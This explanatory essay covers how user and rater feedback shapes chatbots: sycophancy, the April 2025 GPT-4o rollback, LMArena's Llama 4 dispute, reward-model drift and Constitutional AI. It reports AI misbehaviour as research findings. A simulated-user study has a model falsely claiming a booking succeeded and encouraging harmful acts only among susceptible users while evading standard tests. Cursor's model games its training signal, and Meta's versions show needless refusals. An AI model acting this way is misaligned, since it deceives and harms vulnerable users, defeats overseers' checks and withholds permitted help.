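The errors also depended on the user. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent from those who seemed most open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, as a chatbot with a memory feature might do, raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

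## Feedback from users after release

Once a company releases a chatbot, users start judging its answers too. They know things a paid rater can only guess, such as what they meant by a question, and sometimes they find out whether the advice worked. They also rate answers for free, and there are far more of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But users rate answers only when they feel like it, and nobody trains them to do it.

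### How users' signals reach a model

| Signal | What the company learns | How it can affect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Someone liked or disliked one answer | As a training signal |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer to the same prompt the user preferred | As a comparison, like a paid rater's |
| Regenerated answer | The first answer probably disappointed, and some users report whether the second was better | As a comparison, if the user reports one |
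| Written complaint | What went wrong | Through staff or software that turn it into labels or new examples |
| Continued use | Whether people come back | Through the choice of which version to release, or as a training signal |

A thumbs-up doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers can instead use Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that KTO suits the ratings companies get for free.

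OpenAI has confirmed several of these uses. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a 2025 update of GPT-4o. It also looks at these ratings, users' choices between answers, and usage patterns when it tests a new version on a small number of users. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024), OpenAI had earlier trained reward models on users' reports of false answers and further labelled comparisons, which made GPT-4 less prone to fabrication than GPT-3.5.

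When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic keeps a rated Claude conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Because both companies say only that they "may" train on these conversations, a user can't tell whether a particular rating changed anything.

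### What ChatGPT's buttons let people say

Ned Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu, of the Australian National University, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited some through social media and forums, and others through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They used the answers to analyse which actions the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourages, discourages or rules out.

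Seventy-six percent of respondents had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and 63 percent had rated a regenerated answer, but only 29 percent had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, improve ChatGPT for their own purposes or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11 percent of the commenters recalled any follow-up from OpenAI.

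Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design reduces public participation to grading individual answers. A teacher who thinks ChatGPT shouldn't write homework could type that into the comment box, but couldn't discuss it there with other teachers or change the comment later. By May 2024, ChatGPT had narrowed the feedback further by prompting users with categories of complaint after a thumbs-down.

The survey doesn't show that the buttons caused people to write about performance. Perhaps most users care more about whether ChatGPT works. The finding rests on about 150 commenters, all early adopters. OpenAI could test whether the buttons influence comments by showing different feedback forms to randomly chosen users and comparing what they write.

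### Who is missing

Over three-quarters of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents were under 35, 63 percent were men, and 41 percent had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. The researchers warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users, or even those who give feedback. Frequent users in the sample were more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. The few who had given no feedback most often said they didn't know they could.

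People who don't use a chatbot can't rate its responses, even when those responses affect them. For example, someone who receives an insulting email that ChatGPT drafted can't mark it down. OpenAI also doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, so ratings from consumers probably influence training more than ratings from people at work.

Ratings that users volunteer can be misleading even if every one of them is sincere. Suppose a flattering answer pleases 4,000 users and annoys 6,000. If 5 percent of the pleased users click thumbs up and 1 percent of the annoyed users click thumbs down, the company gets 200 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, which is 77 percent approval for an answer that most users disliked. Asking a random sample of users would help, although some of them would ignore the question.

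Many ratings also come too early. A user who immediately rates advice about a quarrel doesn't yet know how the other person will react.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. The April 2025 changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already used several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the weight of each one affects how the model turns out.

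The new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

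The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

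In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its second account, on 2 May, contained more specific promises. OpenAI would:

- include tests for sycophancy in its launch process;
- let problems of behaviour block a launch even when trial users were happy;
- give expert testers' impressions more weight;
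- sometimes add an early trial for users who volunteer;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to let behaviour problems block a launch seems the most useful, because in April OpenAI overruled the testers who had noticed a problem. The volunteer trial could repeat the mistake if the volunteers are the people who most enjoy the new version.

### Were the thumbs to blame?

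OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. OpenAI said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A new signal could have this effect even if the old one stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer's combined score is 0.7 points higher. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would learn to give the honest one 99.9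 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second.

OpenAI hasn't said what the real weights were, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would help show how much the ratings mattered. Each change had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so one of the changes could have caused most of the problem without anyone noticing.

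The case is much stronger evidence against using short-term approval to decide on a release. Whatever made GPT-4o sycophantic, trial users liked the model, and OpenAI took their approval as a reason to release it. A company that trains a model to please users and then tests whether users are pleased can reward flattery in training and fail to catch it in testing.

### Training on simulated approval

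Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns mainly from user approval. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so they used other language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated the conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

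Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged them, so the model learned to do that.

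The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, leaving only 2 percent who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify those few and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

Training would push the model that way because treating the two groups differently earns the highest score. Suppose every user gives 1 point for the kind of reply they like and takes away 1 point for the other kind. A model that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.96 points, one that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that gives each group the replies it likes averages 1.00. The model could tell the groups apart because it saw a description of each user, which presented the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. But the result also held when the descriptions differed in other ways.

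This kind of harm is hard to find. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, someone who checks 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with this mix of users.

Attempts to prevent the harm also had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, did little to stop the harm in the therapy scenario, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, which is harder to detect.

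Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. They argue that a small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn to target those users. Such targeting is a greater danger with user ratings than with paid raters, because a chatbot with a memory may have a good deal of information about its user. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, which limits it to tricks that work on raters in general.

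### Do people prefer flattering advice?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and others to a version that disapproved.

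People who got the endorsement felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. Across all three, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. In one experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from a person thought more highly of it, but it influenced both groups about equally.

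These experiments show directly that users reward flattery, at least in advice about personal conflicts, whereas OpenAI's accounts only suggest that they may. But every participant filled in a questionnaire, while most ChatGPT users don't rate a given answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and participants who said they would come back might not do so. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than enjoying praise.

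Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, which are no longer current. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the author 51 percent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", needs careful reading because it appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). The 51-point gap comes from the forum posts, where the human baseline was zero only because of how the researchers chose them.

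### LMArena and the Llama 4 dispute

Users can also judge models on public voting sites. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Visitors vote between two anonymous models, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores and publishes a ranking. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

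These votes can affect models in several ways. Nvidia, as described earlier, trained reward models on them. Under a policy from September 2025, LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and gives the developers the conversations to help improve the models. Developers can also use the scores to choose which version to release. The site now earns money from this interest through a service for businesses, which reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million within eight months of launch, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

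In April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick did well in LMArena's ranking, but the version voters saw wasn't the one Meta released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that the model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

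Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta hadn't explained that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. That model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The drop suggests that tuning a model for voters can greatly change its rank, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from length, emoticons or better answers.

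Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper argued that companies get an unfair advantage when they test many versions and publish only the best score. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30 percent. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

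Part of the advantage is luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the top scorer's result will be about 20 points too high. Arena replied that any company could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to about 52 percent. Willison was disappointed that the site's first response didn't address the selective publication of scores.

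LMArena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This should correct for luck, and it also means voters judge the released model. But if a company releases a model tuned to please voters, new votes won't lower its score, because voters do prefer its answers.

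## What needs fresh feedback and what carries over

Companies collect users' ratings all the time, but a chatbot already in use doesn't need them to go on answering. Its developer needs fresh ratings to keep training it, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the chatbot's answers change.

### Why a reward model ages

Suppose a model's answers run from 50 to 150 words. Raters usually choose the longer of two answers because the short ones leave things out, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then lengthens the answers to 400 words. Raters would now prefer the shorter of two answers, but they haven't compared any that long, so the reward model keeps giving longer ones higher scores.

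*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons of the old answers wouldn't necessarily help. A reward model is a simplified copy of the raters' judgement, and the copy that best fits the original answers is generally not the one that best fits later answers, even with unlimited data. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its starting point reduces the problem but also limits how much the chatbot can improve.

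The obvious remedy is to have raters compare the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one, which is to reweight the old comparisons:

weight = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

A comparison counts nine times as much if the chatbot now gives both answers three times as often as before, and one-ninth as much if it gives both a third as often. In tests on summarising and chatbot tasks, this reweighting worked better than standard RLHF and DPO. But if the old data contain no 400-word answers, reweighting can't add them.

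*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes updating the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers, using the reward model's own scores to sort them into good and bad. This saves the cost of raters, but a reward model that overrates long answers could sort bad ones into the good group.

### How often developers collect new comparisons

In the last phase of Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and chatbots about once a week for roughly five weeks. Each week they had raters compare answers from the newest chatbots and added the results to the existing training data. They wanted more comparisons between good answers, which the early data lacked. They also gave raters several versions of the chatbot at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied.

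To test whether fresh comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number drawn equally from its three phases. Raters clearly preferred the second. The training settings were the same, so the difference came from the data. Fresher answers may not explain all of it, though, because the group of raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the group's quality probably improved.

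A more recent paper from Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The table shows how often four successive reward models correctly predicted raters' choices in each batch of comparisons. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

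| Latest comparisons used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training, and retraining restored its accuracy. But the September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If changes in the chatbot were the only cause, the reward model's accuracy should have kept falling. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences, so part of the drop may come from differences between batches that are unrelated to age.

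In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of fresh prompts, Meta trained two copies of one model, the first on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the second on prompts from earlier versions. Meta's measure of how deeply users engage with the product was 10.6 percent higher for the first copy, and its measure of how widely they engage was 1.6 percent higher, but neither measures whether answers are correct.

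Cursor, which makes a code editor, has the shortest cycle described here. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. Cursor trains the model using what users do, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed reply. In a trial, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Because the cycle is so short, almost all the data come from the version being trained.

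Other developers manage with old comparisons, as Nvidia did for several of its Nemotron models.

### What repeated rounds achieve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, estimates the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gain in true quality = c × d × ln k

Here d measures how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and c is a constant found by experiment. Going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two, because ln 2 is 0.69, ln 4 is 1.39 and ln 8 is 2.08. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions and must fail at some point, since otherwise ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited improvement. Some errors also remain no matter how many rounds there are.

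Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern in a simulation with small models. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the chatbot from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round, which often left early damage in place. The simulation used a larger reward model with fixed preferences in place of human raters. Real raters' preferences might change, which would be another reason to collect new comparisons.

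Repeated rounds can also create a feedback loop, because developers retrain the reward model on answers the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot has stopped writing short answers, for example, raters can't say they prefer them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this loop as a game between the chatbot and the reward model.

### What carries over between topics

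Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It wrote one in French, though the feedback used to train it was almost entirely in English, while GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. But they chose this example and a similar one about code as illustrations, and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded at either kind of task. They also noticed that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

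Bai and colleagues have firmer evidence. They gave feedback training that included no code to models already trained on code, and the models' scores on a programming test rose. Feedback also improved their larger models on every general test they used except TriviaQA, which tests factual trivia. One would expect this exception if feedback mostly teaches a model how to respond and adds few facts.

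Judgements can carry over between languages too. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average in other languages than reward models trained in those languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tested reinforcement learning in one language at a time and found that much of the improvement carried over to other languages. English was often not the best training language for this. For two of the models, training in Bengali helped Chinese most.

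Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker, and training directly in those languages helped more. *Relic* (2025) likewise found that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in Indian languages with little training data. A model probably has to know a language fairly well from pretraining before judgements in another language can help.

Some habits don't carry over even in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few questions with false premises. Nelson's claim looks stronger if it is about kinds of problems rather than topics. A model that has learned to reject false premises about socks may well reject them about operettas, but it first has to learn to reject them on some topic.

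Meta had to collect extra comparisons for a similar reason. Its chatbot characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model scored the English replies higher. New comparisons and examples cut these failures from 75 percent to 1.5 percent on a difficult test set.

Habits learned in training can also spread to situations where they are unwanted. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, apparently because training had pushed them too hard towards harmlessness. The seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, while the Llama model it was built on scored 68.0 percent.

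### Nelson's plot summaries

In the Scientific American essay, Nelson says that ChatGPT got some plots wrong, but also makes the broader claim that language models "can't even read an encyclopedia page and only make statements consistent with it". This was already too strong in 2023, since even InstructGPT had usually kept to a text it was given.

Chatbots have since gained web search. If someone asks for the plot of *The Pirates of Penzance*, the software can look up a synopsis and add it to the model's input. The model then has to summarise a page instead of recalling a plot from training. Its summary could still get all the names right but miss the joke. Frederic must serve the pirates until his twenty-first birthday, but he was born on 29 February, so he only has a birthday in leap years.

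Chatbots answer questions about obscure facts much more accurately when they can search the web. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong, GPT-4o answered 38 percent correctly in 2024. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 percent in 2025. The test was public by then, so a search might occasionally have found its answers, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

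A correct summary without search would be harder to interpret. Newer models have learned from more text and more feedback, and the essay quotes none of the faulty summaries, so nobody can check exactly what went wrong in 2023. Search is the better test of Nelson's claim because it adds content without adding feedback about the work. If a chatbot gets the plot right only with search, it was missing content.

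### Training cut-offs and changing advice

A model's training cut-off is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. The model lacks information about later events unless its developer trains it again or someone supplies that information in the conversation. A search tool can also supply it when the user asks a question.

One of Nelson's own examples shows how much search can fix. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts, recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 50 and left women in their forties to decide for themselves. In 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. A model whose training ended in 2023 would have been trained only on the old advice. With search, it can find the new recommendation without the extensive retraining that Nelson expected.

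The model still has to search when a question calls for it, even though outdated advice it has learned may show no sign of being outdated, and then evaluate the results. Many pages still give the earlier recommendation, and some pages that disagree are correct for other countries. In England, for example, the NHS invites women for screening from 50. A model that simply followed the majority of pages would repeat the mistake in Nelson's robot bears example, even with better sources.

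Feedback can teach a model to prefer the latest official guidance for the user's country, and a model that learns this habit from questions about mammograms could also apply it to questions about salt. The developer would then need fresh feedback when the habit fails, such as when two reputable health organizations disagree, but not each time a recommendation changes.

### Does judging truth require membership of a society?

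The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that text is enough to teach this kind of judgement. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argues that knowledge belongs to groups and that people acquire it by growing up in them. Children learn their language and the difference between truth and lies in the family. School and work then bring them into more specialised groups, such as chemists or plumbers. Much of what members know is tacit, so nobody can simply write it down for an outsider.

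A language model learns from what these groups have written without having grown up in any of them. Developers then correct it with human feedback, which Collins describes as socialising it retrospectively. He says this is why ChatGPT produces false statements as fluently as true ones. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books. One didn't seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles.

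The strongest reply comes from Collins's own research. He and his colleagues argue that someone immersed deeply enough in a group's language can become hard to distinguish from a member, even without doing the group's work. A person who has talked with physicists for years might discuss an experiment as well as they do without ever having run one. If people can learn that much from language, a model trained on a vast amount of physicists' writing might acquire much of their judgement. Collins would answer that such a person already had an upbringing. But he accepts that future models might acquire an equivalent if they come to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

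When a chatbot invents book titles, that is also weak evidence that it lacks a moral sense. Developers can reduce fabrication by changing the scoring to reward a model for admitting ignorance, and the model doesn't need to have had a childhood for this to work.

Collins's argument is stronger on where the standards come from. The Task Force's advice deserves weight because doctors and researchers run trials, criticise each other's work and sometimes change their minds. A model may learn to recognise which group to trust without a rater's feedback each time, but it still depends on the group to do this work.

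### The supply of human writing

Search also depends on someone having written the page. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that posting on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. That fall is relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it, such as Russian and Chinese programming forums and mathematics forums. Votes on the remaining posts suggested no significant change in quality, so the lost posts were probably not just the worst ones.

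The decline doesn't seem universal. In a 2024 paper, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's communities for programmers. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit.

Many of the missing questions presumably went to chatbots. The companies can keep those conversations, but other developers and the public can't read them, and experienced programmers usually haven't checked the answers. Cursor's data on which edits users keep may replace some of that checking, but only Cursor has this data, and it doesn't show why an edit was good.

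If people write less and models write more, future models will learn from more machine-written text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that when each model learns from the output of the one before, unusual content can disappear first, and then the output can become repetitive or meaningless. They call this model collapse. In one example, a text about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

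Chance alone can cause the first losses. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences in a source, and a model that has learned the source perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train the next model. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of those sentences contains the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. If each new model is trained the same way, the chance of losing the fact within ten generations is about 84 percent.

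This assumes that developers throw away the original text each time. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers are more likely to add new text to what they already have. In a simple mathematical model, they showed that if each generation's data replace the previous data, error grows in proportion to the number of generations and reaches ten times its first value after ten. If the data accumulate, error is only 1.55 times its first value after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64 times. Their experiments with language and image models also found that keeping the original data prevented collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

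The reply is convincing about collapse, since developers have little reason to delete their old collections. It offers less comfort about new knowledge. Keeping every Stack Overflow answer from 2020 will preserve what programmers knew then, but it won't explain an error in software released this year. (Human text is also harder to identify than it was, now that even paid raters sometimes submit AI-written work.)

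### Changes between versions

Each new round of training can also cause unintended changes. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. Anyone relying on the model's answers would have seen them reverse, even though it hadn't lost an ability.

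Meta's 15 versions give a longer record. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement, so the training usually achieved its main aim. But other qualities got worse in some versions. The rate of needless refusals on one set of prompts rose above 30 percent in the fifth and sixth versions, which Meta tested before the public launch, and later settled at about 20 percent. Emoji use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions. Meta corrected both problems within a few versions, but the public was already using the product when the emoji problem appeared.

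The twelfth version was the only one of the eight that failed. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, an unusually good result, but on prompts from internal testers it did so in only 43.7 percent. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning. It also tries to keep a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65 percent, because a higher rate may mean that training has exploited the reward model's mistakes.

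Cursor tests every new version of its model before release because an update can turn out worse in unexpected ways, but it has still had to correct some odd habits. Its training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later the model began asking users clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. A few clarifying questions are useful, but its rate of editing would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't been tracking it.

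## Replacing raters with models, written rules and automatic tests

Cursor's training signal still comes from people, because programmers decide which edits to keep. Many AI developers now also train on signals that don't come from users or raters. In the early days of RLHF, human data was the only workable source of good answers and reliable comparisons, but Lambert recounts that this changed quickly as models improved. Nelson predicted that human labour would always be necessary. Whether he was right depends on how much human judgement each substitute still needs.

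### AI feedback

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic described a way to make a chatbot harmless without asking raters which answers were harmful. A model made those judgements instead, using 16 written principles.

Training had two phases. In the first, a model that RLHF had already made helpful answered a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then used one of the principles to criticise its answer and rewrote it. TDWI (2026), a site about data and AI, gives examples of questions for such a critique, including whether the answer is honest and whether it respects the person's autonomy. Anthropic repeated the critique and rewrite several times for each request, then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers.

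In the second phase, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which was better according to a written principle. Anthropic trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities. If the judge gave answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, the training value was 0.8, whereas a single rater's choice of A would have counted as 1. Anthropic combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

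Raters found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and less evasive when it refused. But people had still made all the helpfulness comparisons, and raters had trained the model that wrote the first answers. Anthropic's researchers had also chosen the principles, in a way they admitted was fairly ad hoc.

A group at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the original model 71 percent of the time. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73 percent. When people compared summaries from the two trained models, they preferred each about equally often. On a test of harmlessness, 88 percent of the answers were harmless after AI feedback and 76 percent after human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI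 comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. So by 2023 a model could replace human raters in training for some tasks, although the researchers still needed human raters to evaluate the results.

Anthropic later used the approach to shape Claude's personality. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the company describes having Claude write messages relevant to a character trait, answer each in several ways and rank the answers by how well they fit the trait. People didn't compare the answers, but staff still wrote the traits and adjusted them by hand.

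### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Claude models, which help to apply the rules, also helped to write them by commenting on drafts and often supplying first-draft text for the human authors.

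The older constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains Anthropic's reasons. The company thinks unexplained rules can have unwanted side effects. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping users in other situations too.

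Anthropic calls Claude's constitution the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and other training is supposed to be consistent with it. Claude uses the constitution to produce data that Anthropic can train later versions on, including documents about the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers.

Anthropic reports that training Claude on model-written documents about its constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour, and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehaviour then fell to zero on a test where it faced such dilemmas itself while using software tools. These are a company's results on its own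 tests, but they suggest that a few well-chosen examples can affect behaviour in quite different situations.

Written rules still need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge, who has to consider things like justice or policy when statutes and earlier cases support more than one outcome. Claude's constitution puts ethics above helpfulness, but Claude is supposed to weigh the two "holistically" and not by strict rank. Suppose a manager wants help writing a harsh but accurate reference for a former employee. The priority of ethics over helpfulness doesn't by itself determine how harsh the letter should be. If a Claude model ranks possible letters for training, the result depends on how that model interprets the constitution, which depends on its pretraining and on earlier feedback.

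In Coyne's terms, an AI judge can extend its designers' judgement to new cases, perhaps more consistently than hired raters. But it can't have the authority of a representative panel, because that authority comes from who the panel's members are.

### Answers that software can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether a final number is correct or whether code passes a test. The best-known model trained with such rewards is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

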